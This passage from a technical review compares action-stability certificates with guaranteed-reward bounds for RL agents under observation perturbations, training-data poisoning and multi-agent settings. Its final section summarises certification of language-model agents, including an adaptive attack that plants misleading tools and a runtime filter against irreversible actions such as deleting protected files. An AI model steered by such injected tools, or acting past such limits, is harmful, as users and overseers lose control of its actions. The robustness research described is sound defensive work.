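| Highway, little noise | CARRL | CARRL |
| Highway, more noise | SA-DQN (attacks) | RADIAL-DQN |

In each Atari game, one method ranks first on both kinds of certificate, which suggests that stable actions and high guaranteed reward often go together. In Highway, different methods rank first on the two certificates when there is more noise. In Cartpole, GradDQN tolerates heavy noise but has a lower guaranteed reward than any other method in the tree search.

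The reward searches covered only 200 steps in the Atari games and 10 in Cartpole and Highway. Wu and colleagues also changed the scoring of one Atari game so that losing a ball carried no penalty, which let the search abandon unpromising paths. They call the game Freeway, but the description fits only Pong. A high guaranteed reward in that test means that the agent is sure to win points early on, not that it avoids losing them.

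#### When more noise changes the answer

The agreement in Freeway depends on the amount of noise. RADIAL-DQN's certified radius peaks at 1.6 when σ is 1.0 and then shrinks as σ increases. The radii of both SA-DQN versions keep growing and exceed 2.0 when σ is 4.0, so RADIAL-DQN is no longer the most stable agent at that noise level.

More noise can also make an agent's actions more stable while lowering its guaranteed reward. For the version of SA-DQN trained with bound propagation, the certified radius grows steadily with the noise level σ. But at a tiny attack budget of 0.001, the search guaranteed three crossings with σ = 0.005 and only one with large σ.

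The certificate for the attack-trained version of SA-DQN depends heavily on the certification method. In Freeway, bound propagation certified none of its actions when each pixel could change by up to 1/255. Smoothing gives it an ℓ2 radius above 2.0. If the noise applies to the network's 84 by 84 input, this radius covers changing every pixel at once by about 6/255.

The two results are consistent because the smoothed policy is a different policy. A σ of 4.0 is four times the full range from black to white, so a single noisy frame shows almost nothing of the game. The policy averages over 10,000 such frames. An agent may still score in Freeway under this much noise because it can do so by mostly going up.

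#### Training for a larger radius

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have a larger certified radius and then attacks them. Its attack tries each action as a target and looks for the one with the lowest Q-value, so it aims at harmful actions more directly than untargeted PGD does. The tests cover Highway, Freeway, Pong and Bank Heist. In Highway, the agents tolerated stronger perturbations than agents trained with other methods.

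This is somewhat better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of unrelated agents, because the training deliberately increases the radius. But the training changes the whole network, which also affects how well the agent plays. Other recent work certifies the reward itself, and Li and colleagues extend such guarantees to risk-sensitive agents, which give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### Which steps lack a certificate?

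The ACR does not show when the uncertified steps occur. For Pong, Wu and colleagues matched the periodic rise and fall of the certified radius to what was happening on the screen. In the two rallies they illustrate, each about 80 frames long, the radius follows the same cycle:

1. The ball starts towards the opponent. The agent has nothing urgent to do, and the radius is small.
2. The opponent hits the ball back, and the radius begins to grow as the agent moves into position.
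3. The ball approaches the agent's paddle. Every move now matters, and the radius rises quickly.
4. The opponent misses the agent's return and the ball leaves the screen. The radius drops sharply.

In these rallies, the agent's actions are most stable when a mistake would lose a point and least stable when almost any action would work. A smoothed agent's Q-values probably differ most when the choice of action matters most, and a larger difference lets the proof cover larger perturbations.

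If bound propagation follows the same pattern, that would explain how RADIAL-A3C can win every Pong game by 21 points, even on the greedy worst-case path, with an ACR of only 75.53%. The uncertified steps, about a quarter of the total, would mostly occur when the ball is far away. Averages over whole games hide this, so a plot of certified steps against time would be more informative for Pong than the ACR alone. Such a pattern is less likely to protect reward in a game where an early choice that seems unimportant determines what the agent can earn later.

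## What happens to reward when agents are trained for certification?

Training for certification requires a network to earn reward while keeping the certified bounds for its chosen action from overlapping those for the other actions. A policy that ignores its observations meets the second requirement perfectly but usually earns little reward. Some agents trained this way seem to have collapsed into such a policy, while others kept nearly all their clean reward. In a few robot tasks, robust training even increased clean reward.

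### Two penalties for overlapping limits

SA-DQN keeps the ordinary DQN loss, which pulls each Q-value towards the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value at the next step. For each training frame s, it adds

penalty = max( M, −c ), where M is the largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)

Here a\* is the top action on the unaltered frame, and M is taken over every permitted image ŝ and every rival action a. M is positive if an attacker can make some rival score higher than a\*. The penalty is smallest when every rival scores at least c below a\* on every permitted image. Because the true M is too hard to compute, one version of SA-DQN estimates it with an attack and the other replaces it with a certified upper bound. Zhang and colleagues describe c only as "a small positive constant", while Oikarinen and colleagues give it as 1.

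RADIAL-DQN's penalty is a sum over all rivals:

penalty = Σ gap(a) × max( 0, U(s, a) − L(s, a\*) + ½ gap(a) )

In this formula, a\* is the action the agent took, usually its top choice, and gap(a) is how far the Q-value of a rival action a lies below that of a\* on the unaltered frame. U and L are the certified upper and lower limits. In the Atari games, the total loss is 0.8 times the ordinary loss plus 0.2 times this penalty.

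Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 5.0 and a lower limit of 4.6. The table shows what each of three possible rivals would cost on its own, with c = 1 and separate limits for each action:

| Rival's Q-value | Rival's upper limit | SA-DQN penalty above its minimum | RADIAL-DQN penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.95 | 5.25 | 1.65 | 0.03 |
| 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.20 | 8.80 |

SA-DQN penalises the first rival most, although switching to it would lose only 0.05. RADIAL-DQN penalises the third rival most, because switching to it would lose 4.0. The second rival already passes certification, but both methods still penalise it because they also require a margin.

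### What a fixed margin does to Q-values

In the earlier Freeway example, waiting for one step lowered the value of a distant crossing by only 0.0037. A margin of 1 requires a gap between the two actions' Q-values about 270 times as large. To reach that gap, the network has to raise one Q-value or lower the other, so at least one of them must be wrong by about 0.5 or more. That is a large error, because Atari training usually clips each reward to between −1 and 1.

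RADIAL-DQN uses a margin of half the gap, which correct Q-values can satisfy if the certified limits are tight enough. A margin equal to the whole gap would leave the limits no room to move, so the coefficient on the gap must be below 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues support this argument by comparing each agent's Q-values with the discounted reward it then earned. In the Freeway episode mentioned earlier, SA-DQN's overestimates were larger than RADIAL-DQN's errors. This is only one episode, and inflated Q-values do not necessarily lead to bad play, since the agent uses only their order to choose actions. SA-DQN earns less clean reward than RADIAL-DQN in Freeway but more in Road Runner. Errors can still disrupt learning, because each Q-value helps set the training target for the step before it.

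### Policies that became stable but poor

If a network gives the same Q-values for every image, its certified upper and lower limits are equal. If its top action also leads by a large enough margin, both penalties are at their minimum. Only the ordinary loss trains the network to use the image, so a robustness requirement that is too strict can outweigh that loss.

Oikarinen and colleagues varied the coefficient that sets RADIAL-DQN's margin, which is normally 0.5:

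| Game | Margin coefficient | Clean reward | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,214.5 | 1,257 | 1,113.5 |
| Bank Heist | 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| Bank Heist | 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| Road Runner | 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| Road Runner | 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
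| Road Runner | 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

With a coefficient of 0.75, the attacks had no effect on the average score in either game. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed to something simple. At 5/255, the Road Runner agent keeps 100% of its clean reward and the default agent keeps only 54%, but the default agent earns almost five times as much. The share of reward an agent keeps can therefore be as misleading as its action certification rate (ACR) when the clean reward is low.

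Loosening the margin did not help either. With no margin, the agents were not robust enough, and a margin of 0.25 cut clean reward in Road Runner by more than half. A weaker requirement should not reduce reward more than a stricter one, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of that drop.

The original penalty falls to zero if the agent takes its lowest-rated action while exploring, because no other action is rated below it. A symmetric version adds a matching term for actions rated above the one taken. In Bank Heist, the symmetric version gave a slightly lower clean reward than the original (1,325) but a higher reward at attack strength 5/255 (1,305). In Road Runner, it did worse at every attack strength.

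#### Penalising every movement

Another version of RADIAL-DQN computes the largest value that the ordinary loss could take under attack. If B is the training target for the action taken, the loss is

max[ (B − L(s, a\*))², (B − U(s, a\*))² ] + Σ max[ (Q(s, a) − L(s, a))², (Q(s, a) − U(s, a))² ]

where the sum covers the other actions. This loss discourages any movement in any Q-value, even if the movement could never change the agent's choice.

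In Freeway, this loss produced the agent mentioned earlier, with an ACR of 100% and a score of 21.75 at every attack strength. In Pong, the ACR was 95%, but the clean reward was only 9.9. In Road Runner, the same loss produced an agent that earned 40,815 without an attack, but only 4,240 at an attack strength of 1/255 and nothing at 3/255. A loss built from certified limits therefore does not guarantee that the finished agent will have certificates.

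The tightness of the limits used in training also matters. Zhang and colleagues avoided simple interval limits because they found them too loose for stable training. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with interval limits, it still won every Pong game without an attack but scored 0 in Bank Heist, both without an attack and at every attack strength. RADIAL-DQN works with interval limits, and tighter limits raised its clean reward in Freeway from 33.2 to 34.0 but lowered it in Road Runner from 44,495 to 35,240.

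Simulated robots show a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues report that a heavier penalty in SA-PPO gives tighter limits on the robot's actions but lowers performance.

### Why added noise lowers clean reward

Certificates based on smoothing require the agent to play with noise added to its observations. The agents above learned from clean or very slightly changed frames, so noisy frames are unfamiliar to them. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes a typical pixel by about 20 brightness steps, while RADIAL-DQN's training allows for a change of one step.

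Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, measured the damage and proposed a remedy called S-DQN. The table shows clean rewards, with σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in Road Runner:

| Agent | Noise | Pong | Freeway | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | no | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 |
| Standard DQN | yes | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 |
| S-DQN built on standard DQN | yes | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 |
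| RADIAL-DQN | no | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 |
| RADIAL-DQN | yes | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN | yes | 21.0 | 33.0 | 39,380 |

Two agents that play Pong perfectly without noise lose almost every point with it. In Freeway, four agents all average 22.2 when they receive noisy frames, close to the 21.75 of the fully certified agent above. They may all have resorted to going up regardless of the traffic.

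S-DQN starts with a finished Q-network and leaves it unchanged. It puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of it and trains only the denoiser. If s̃ is the noisy frame and D(s̃) the cleaned one, the loss combines two terms:

- The reconstruction term is the average squared difference between the pixels of D(s̃) and those of the true frame s.
- The reward term compares Q(D(s̃), a) with the usual training target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), which comes from the clean next frame.

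The reward term probably matters most for small objects. The ball in Pong covers very few pixels, so erasing it barely affects the average pixel error but can completely change the Q-values.

During play, S-DQN makes many noisy copies of the frame and cleans each one. Each copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. The certified radius uses Wu and colleagues' formula, but p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two actions instead of rescaled average Q-values. Rescaling makes the radius depend on the range of possible outputs. In an example from Sun and colleagues with average values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, the radius is 0.007 if outputs can range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they range from −3.5 to 3.5. Votes avoid this problem because their shares always lie between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues also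 warn that underestimating the output range can make the radius too large, but Wu and colleagues' clipping prevents this.

#### Reward under a better attack

S-DQN also scored higher under attack. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, the version built on RADIAL-DQN scored 20.8 in Pong, 32.0 in Freeway and 13,020 in Road Runner. RADIAL-DQN without noise scored −21.0, 21.0 and 620. The version built on a standard DQN did well in Pong but scored 0 in Road Runner at budgets of 0.03 and above. Each score is an average over only five episodes.

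Sun and colleagues needed a new attack for these tests because ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) finds changes that work on a noise-free frame, which the smoothed agent never uses. Their attack adds fresh noise at every step of the search. In Freeway, at a budget of 0.05, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's score from 34.0 to 32.0, while the new attack lowered it to 6.6. Earlier results for smoothed agents under ordinary PGD may therefore overstate their robustness, though this does not affect their certificates.

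#### Two certificates for two policies

"Certified" has two meanings for S-DQN. The radius guarantees a single action of the agent that chooses actions by vote. The certified reward bound applies to a percentile of the total score of an agent that acts on one noisy copy per step. Neither certificate automatically covers the other agent.

For the S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN, the average radius was 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in Road Runner. The Pong and Freeway averages are close to the largest the test could produce. With 100 samples and a 5% error probability for each estimate, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.16σ, or 0.116 when σ = 0.1. More samples could give larger radii, but 0.116 is about a third of the length needed to change every pixel by one brightness step.

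RADIAL-DQN with noise and average Q-values has a reported radius of zero in all three games, partly because of the sample size. With only 100 samples, rather than the 10,000 that Wu and colleagues used, their method can't certify an action unless the top two values differ by about a quarter of the output range.

In long games, the bound on total score covers only very small attacks. Sun and colleagues use 1,000 recorded games and episodes of 2,500 steps, so a change of length ε at every step has a combined length of √2,500 × ε, or 50ε. With σ = 0.1, they can bound the median score only up to an ε of about 0.006, which is equivalent to changing one pixel per frame by 1.5 brightness steps.

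#### Training robots with noise

Robot agents tolerate noise better, so Sun and colleagues simply train them with it and call the result S-PPO. At each step, the robot computes motor commands from several noisy copies of its sensor readings and uses their median. With rewards rescaled and averaged over Walker2d and Hopper, standard PPO had a clean reward of 0.870. Adding noise only after training lowered this to 0.783, while S-PPO reached 0.929, so training with noise more than recovered the lost reward.

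### Training for a larger radius

CAMP, the training method from *CAMP in the Odyssey*, targets a guarantee about total reward. With policy smoothing, the global certified radius is the largest total attack budget for which the guaranteed reward stays at or above a chosen level. A program finds this radius by trial and error after thousands of recorded games, so training cannot increase it directly.

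CAMP instead widens the gap between the two highest Q-values at each step, which increases the radius within which a single action stays the same. For a noisy frame, the penalty is

λ × max( 0, η − [Q(s + Δ, a₁) − Q(s + Δ, a₂)] )

where Δ is the noise, a₁ and a₂ are the top two actions, and λ sets the strength. The target η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch of training data. Unlike SA-DQN's fixed margin, this target adapts to the scale of the Q-values, but it is even more demanding, since few frames can have a gap as wide as the whole range.

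When the designers added this penalty to the ordinary loss, the network overestimated its Q-values, so they train two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the ordinary way from noisy frames. The primary network, which plays the game, learns to copy the reference network's choices and receives the penalty. It only has to rank actions, so inflated scores no longer matter. The reference network also checks that a₁ is better than a₂, so that training does not make a wrong choice more stable. RS-DQN and SortRL separate the two tasks in a similar way.

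CAMP was compared with ordinary training on noisy frames, using 10,000 recorded games for each certificate. The largest gain came in the pole-balancing task when the agent received five frames at a time. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward there for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did clearly better in Highway, but the gains in the Atari games were smaller.

When trained and tested without noise, CAMP agents earned almost as much reward as ordinarily trained agents. They scored 4.00 in the hard setting of Freeway, the same as ordinary agents, and won 91% of one-point Pong games, compared with 90%. In the five-frame pole task, they scored 195.8, compared with 199.5. CAMP training took about twice as long in most tasks. In Freeway, for example, it took 29.75 GPU-hours instead of 14.60.

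A higher guaranteed reward did not require every action to be stable. Over 10,000 pole-balancing games, the smallest gap between the top two Q-values was 0 for ordinary training and never more than about 0.0002 for CAMP, so the CAMP agent had almost no certified radius at its worst step.

### Caution and pruning

Li and colleagues reported in September 2026 that as they made risk-sensitive agents more cautious, the certified bound first rose and then fell. This bound is a lower limit on a risk-sensitive measure of total reward when the attacker has one budget for the whole episode.

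A simple calculation with the policy-smoothing formula for expected reward shows how this can happen. Suppose three agents each earn a fixed score in most games and nothing in the rest, and the attacker's total budget equals σ:

| Agent | Score when it succeeds | Success rate, no attack | Average, no attack | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Cautious | 7 | 99% | 6.9 | 6.4 |
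| Very cautious | 3 | 99.97% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Making an agent more cautious raises its guarantee at first because failures become rarer. Once few failures remain to prevent, more caution only reduces reward. Average reward without an attack falls as caution increases, even while the guarantee is rising, so the agent with the best guarantee may not be the best choice when attacks are unlikely.

Pedley and colleagues report that pruning a network's connections raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of clean performance. Their guarantees depend on how far the agent's action can move under attack. The neuron 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 from the earlier example shows why pruning can help. With a budget of 0.1, its sum can move by 0.5 in either direction. Pruning the connection to x₂ reduces this to 0.2, but the neuron also loses any useful information x₂ carried.

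This kind of gain does not translate directly into guaranteed reward. For SA-PPO in Hopper, for example, the total-variation bound was about 20 times the largest possible loss, so reducing it by a quarter would still not rule out any possible loss.

### When robust training raises clean reward

Zhang and colleagues found the clearest gain in Humanoid. Standard PPO earned a clean reward of 5,271, while SA-PPO earned 6,401 when trained with bound propagation and 6,624 when trained with an attack-like search. They trained agents with each method at least 15 times, and SA-PPO consistently did better, so the gain was not due to a single lucky run.

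The penalty may make a difficult task easier to learn. In Humanoid, the standard agent reached a reward of only about 2,000 with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for PPO, so Zhang and colleagues had to search for better settings. SA-PPO did well with both sets. The version trained without certified limits scored highest, so the benefit probably comes from discouraging abrupt changes in action rather than from certification itself.

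Results were mixed on other robot tasks. With DDPG, the penalty raised clean reward from 1,487 to 2,254 in Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 in Walker2d, but lowered it slightly in Hopper and Reacher. Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL-PPO beat standard PPO in Walker2d (5,252 against 3,635) and Hopper (3,738 against 2,741), but did worse in HalfCheetah (4,724 against 5,566). In the 2021 tests with learned attackers, SA-PPO's clean reward in HalfCheetah was about half that of standard PPO.

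The cost can also depend on whether the agent has seen a level before. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of three games and then tested them on the full range of levels:

| Game | Standard PPO, training levels | RADIAL-PPO, training levels | Standard PPO, full range | RADIAL-PPO, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 28.03 | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| CoinRun | 8.31 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.66 |
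| Jumper | 8.69 | 6.59 | 4.22 | 3.85 |

RADIAL-PPO gets less reward than standard PPO on the training levels in all three games, but on the full range of levels it ties in two and is only slightly behind in the third. Part of standard PPO's advantage may therefore come from details of the training levels that do not help elsewhere. But these figures are for agents that always take their most probable action. When the agents instead choose at random according to their probabilities, standard PPO is ahead on the full range in all three games, with 7.99 against 7.14 in CoinRun.

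## Does the gap remain for poisoned training data and other kinds of agent?

Stable actions also don't guarantee high reward when an attacker tampers with an agent's training data instead of its observations. In Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, one defence tolerates more poisoned data than another but earns less than half as much reward. Certified reward bounds exist for poisoned data too, and in the one published comparison they are well below the reward measured after an attack. Similarly, stability doesn't guarantee high reward for teams of agents. Recent certificates for language-model agents cover either actions or outcomes.

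### Poisoned recordings

Some agents learn only from recordings of earlier play, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. Each recording, or trajectory, lists the states, actions and rewards of one episode. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or rewrites some trajectories before training. The trained agent then receives unaltered observations, so any harm comes from what it learned.

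For poisoned training data, the attacker's budget is a number of trajectories. An action certificate proves that the agent would take the same action in a given state after training on any dataset within that budget. A reward certificate gives a lower bound on the total reward of any agent trained on such a dataset. Nobody can retrain an agent on every possible poisoned dataset, so the available methods change the training to limit how much a few trajectories can affect the agent.

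### Many policies and one vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the recordings into 30, 50 or 100 parts, trains a separate policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents (for Atari games, the sum of its pixel values), so changing one trajectory cannot move any other to a different part.

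Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one policy, which the proof treats as entirely under the attacker's control. Replacing a trajectory can affect two policies and counts as two changes. Each corrupted policy can take one vote from the winning action and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Apart from ties, the vote therefore survives

K = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

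Suppose 50 policies cast 30 votes for going up, 13 for staying put and 7 for going down. Going up leads by 17 votes, so it would still win if any eight votes changed, by 22 to 21 at worst.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can be certified against at most 25 changed trajectories, however large the dataset is. That is about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset.

Wu and colleagues also tried pooling votes over time, because the lead can be small at critical moments. In their example, six policies split three to three on the current frame, so corrupting one policy can reverse the result. Over the last seven frames, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, a lead of 30. Corrupting a policy that always voted for the leading action can reduce that lead by 14, so the pooled result stays the same even if two policies are corrupted.

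They compared three voting rules. One uses only the current step, one pools the last four steps, and one chooses a window of up to five steps each time. The table shows results for 30 policies trained with DQN. Highway is the driving simulation mentioned earlier.

| Game | Voting rule | Average changes tolerated | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | current step | 9.90 | 10.90 |
| Freeway | four steps | 10.21 | 12.00 |
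| Freeway | flexible window | 10.30 | 11.45 |
| Breakout | current step | 1.08 | 58.65 |
| Breakout | four steps | 1.28 | 13.50 |
| Breakout | flexible window | 0.85 | 36.00 |
| Highway | current step | 4.38 | 28.07 |
| Highway | four steps | 2.99 | 12.69 |
| Highway | flexible window | 3.75 | 23.55 |

In this Breakout comparison, the four-step rule tolerates the most changes and earns the least reward. It tolerates more changes than the current-step rule in only two of the six combinations of training method and number of policies. But in all six, it tolerates more changes than the flexible window and earns less than half as much reward.

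Pooling works in Freeway because the agent mostly keeps going up. In Breakout the paddle often has to reverse, and votes from earlier frames delay the reversal. Highway also requires quick reactions, but the agent changed its action at only 25% of steps with the four-step rule, compared with 60% with the current-step rule.

### From votes to a reward bound

As with attacks on observations, the reward in a deterministic game is guaranteed if the agent's action at every step of clean play stays the same when K training trajectories are changed. For larger budgets, Wu and colleagues adapt the tree search from *CROP*, increasing the number of changed trajectories instead of the size of the change to an observation.

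The search needs to know which actions K changes could cause. Let n(a) be the number of votes for action a. Ignoring ties, a can win if

the sum over all other actions a′ of max( 0, n(a′) − n(a) − K ) ≤ K

The attacker's best plan is to make K policies vote for a, raising a's total to n(a) + K. If any other action has more votes than that, the attacker must remove the excess, and can take those votes only from the same K policies. In the example with 50 policies, staying put becomes possible at nine changes and going down at twelve. The search therefore has to follow two branches from that frame with nine to eleven changes, and three with twelve or more.

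The bound involves no noise, so it has no sampling error. It can still be too low because the search checks each state separately. One branch may combine two changed actions that require the attacker to corrupt different sets of policies, with more than K policies in total.

Computation again limits the length of the games that can be certified. Wu and colleagues certified 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway. Without poisoning, the current-step rule with 50 DQN policies scored only 4 points in the Freeway test and 2 in Breakout, so these bounds cover little of a normal game.

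Mostly the same training methods do well on both certificates, but the best voting rule can depend on which certificate is used. In Freeway, the flexible window usually gives the most stable actions, but the four-step rule sometimes gives a higher reward bound. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may be able to manipulate the choice of window, or that their list of possible actions is too long for the flexible window.

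### Differential privacy as a defence

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace voting on separate data with randomised training. Their proof uses differential privacy, a property originally designed to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's data went into it. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

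probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^c × probability that M(D′) is in S + δ

Here c (usually written ε) and δ are small numbers. Applying the definition repeatedly extends it to datasets that differ in several records, with larger values of c and δ.

To achieve this, each training update uses a random sample of the data, limits each record's influence to a fixed maximum and adds Gaussian noise. A record can be a whole trajectory or a single step of one. Treating each step as a record covers an attacker who edits individual steps after the trajectories have been recorded.

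The same inequality leads to both certificates. Suppose total reward lies between 0 and b, and c and δ already allow for all the poisoned records. Then

expected reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) × (expected clean reward − b × δ)

With a clean reward of 87, b = 100, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.61 × 86, or about 52. Computing this bound requires no search, so the method also works for long games, games of chance and robots with continuous commands.

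To certify actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies, each with fresh randomness, and take a majority vote. If two actions have true vote shares of 80% and 20%, the same c and δ guarantee that after poisoning the first keeps at least 48% and the second gets at most 34%, so the majority still chooses the first action. This certificate applies to the majority vote, whereas the reward bound applies to a slightly different agent, the average policy that the randomised training produces.

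More training noise makes actions more stable but lowers clean reward. In Breakout, raising the noise level from 1 to 2 increased the average number of poisoned trajectories DQN tolerated from 3.2 to 16.9 and reduced its clean reward from 367 to 268. For C51, which learns the distribution of future rewards instead of their average, the number tolerated rose from 3.9 to 21.7 and clean reward fell from 369 to 103. At the higher noise level, C51's actions are more stable than DQN's, but it earns less than half as much clean reward.

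Certified robustness also depends on the mathematics used to track privacy. At noise level 2 in Freeway, the standard definition of differential privacy certifies DQN's actions against an average of 0.7 poisoned trajectories, while a tighter variant, Rényi differential privacy, certifies them against 58.7.

Liu and colleagues report that their reward bound in Freeway stays above half the clean reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Much of this difference comes from dataset size. Their dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70. COPA's 0.008% corresponds to about 10 of the 121,892 trajectories in the original experiment. The newer bound therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories, although the two methods count replacements differently.

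### The bound and the measured reward

Liu and colleagues compared the reward bound with actual attacks in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 2,000 recorded trajectories. One attack replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers, and the other reversed their sign. The scores use a different scale from the earlier HalfCheetah results. Training without noise or poisoning gives 96.5 on this scale.

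| Trajectories poisoned | Reward, random rewards | Reward, reversed rewards | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The measured rewards are averages over 150 runs. An attack gives an upper limit on worst-case reward and a proof gives a lower limit, so the worst case should lie between 48.8 and 68.5 with 10% of trajectories poisoned, and between 23.2 and 61.0 with 20%. The range is nearly twice as wide at 20%.

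The gap may come from weak attacks, a loose proof or both. Both attacks changed only the rewards, while the certificate also allows the attacker to rewrite states and actions, so the agent might not keep 61 points against a more capable attacker. The gap also doesn't measure how stable the agent's actions are, because this action certificate requires a finite list of actions and HalfCheetah's motor commands are continuous.

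The bound depends on an estimate of clean reward from 500 games, ten for each of 50 trained policies. At the stated 99.9% confidence, the allowance for sampling error should lower that estimate by 8.7% of the reward range. The paper's printed formula adds this allowance instead of subtracting it, which would make the bound too high. The calculation also treats the 500 games as independent, but games played by the same policy are not independent samples of the training process.

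### Teams of agents

In a cooperative team, each agent has its own observation and all agents share one reward. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to these observations and certifies the action each agent chooses most often. The team's radius at a given step is the smallest radius among its certified agents. The chances of error add up across agents as well as steps. Changing an agent's action may not change the team's reward, so the method accounts for how much each agent's action matters.

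For total reward, they search a tree that also follows an agent's second most frequent action when the first cannot be certified. They tested two training methods. VDN adds up the agents' separate values, while QMIX combines them with a neural network. With a noise level of 0.03, the results were:

| Game | Method | Certified change | Lower bound on reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
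| Checkers, two agents | VDN | 0.0117 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, two agents | QMIX | 0.0144 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, four agents | VDN | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Switch, four agents | QMIX | 0.0173 | −20 | −20 |

QMIX tolerates larger changes than VDN in both games but earns much less reward. Mu and colleagues think that VDN lets one agent settle for a simple strategy once another has learned a useful one. In their view, this brings reward quickly but leaves the team more vulnerable.

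The bounds equal the reward under projected gradient descent in all four rows, which would make them exact if the proof holds. The weak point is that when the search follows two actions, its radius guarantees only that together they keep at least half of the votes. A third action could still win, for example with 45% of the votes against 28% and 27%, and the search would not have explored it.

### Agents built on language models

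Language-model agents choose among software tools or write replies, often over many steps. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) certifies the agent's actions. In each trial, an attack adds misleading tools over several rounds and adapts to the agent's earlier choices. The agent fails the trial if it makes a single wrong choice. Repeated trials give a statistical upper limit on the probability that every choice is correct. This limit shows how vulnerable the agent is to a specified family of attacks, but it does not guarantee a minimum accuracy against all attacks.

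*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies the state-adversarial framework of Zhang and colleagues to conversations. It certifies that replies stay safe over k turns, which is again a guarantee about actions. If each turn is certified safe with probability p, multiplying across turns gives pᵏ, so 95% per turn falls to about 60% over ten turns. The paper combines this kind of bound with one based on the persistence of safe behaviour.

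*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) adds up the error rates of a security agent's stages to bound the risk that at least one stage makes an error. Three stages with error rates of 5% each have a combined risk of at most 15%. The true risk is lower if the errors tend to occur on the same difficult cases, and the paper's method can certify part of that reduction. This guarantee is also about the separate decisions.

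*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) certifies an outcome instead. It bounds the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm, such as deleting a protected file, within a set number of steps. A filter lists the tool calls permitted in each situation and always allows the agent to stop and hand over to a person. The method estimates from logs what each call may lead to, then assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted call. If that call causes harm at most 1% of the time, the risk over 20 steps is at most about 18%.

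The guarantee therefore holds even if the model changes any of its actions or an operator replaces the model. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. But the certificate does not cover task success. A filter that permits only stopping has a certified risk of zero, and Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". They therefore look for a filter that meets the risk limit while blocking as few useful actions as possible.

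None of these four works pairs a certificate for an agent's actions with one for its task success.
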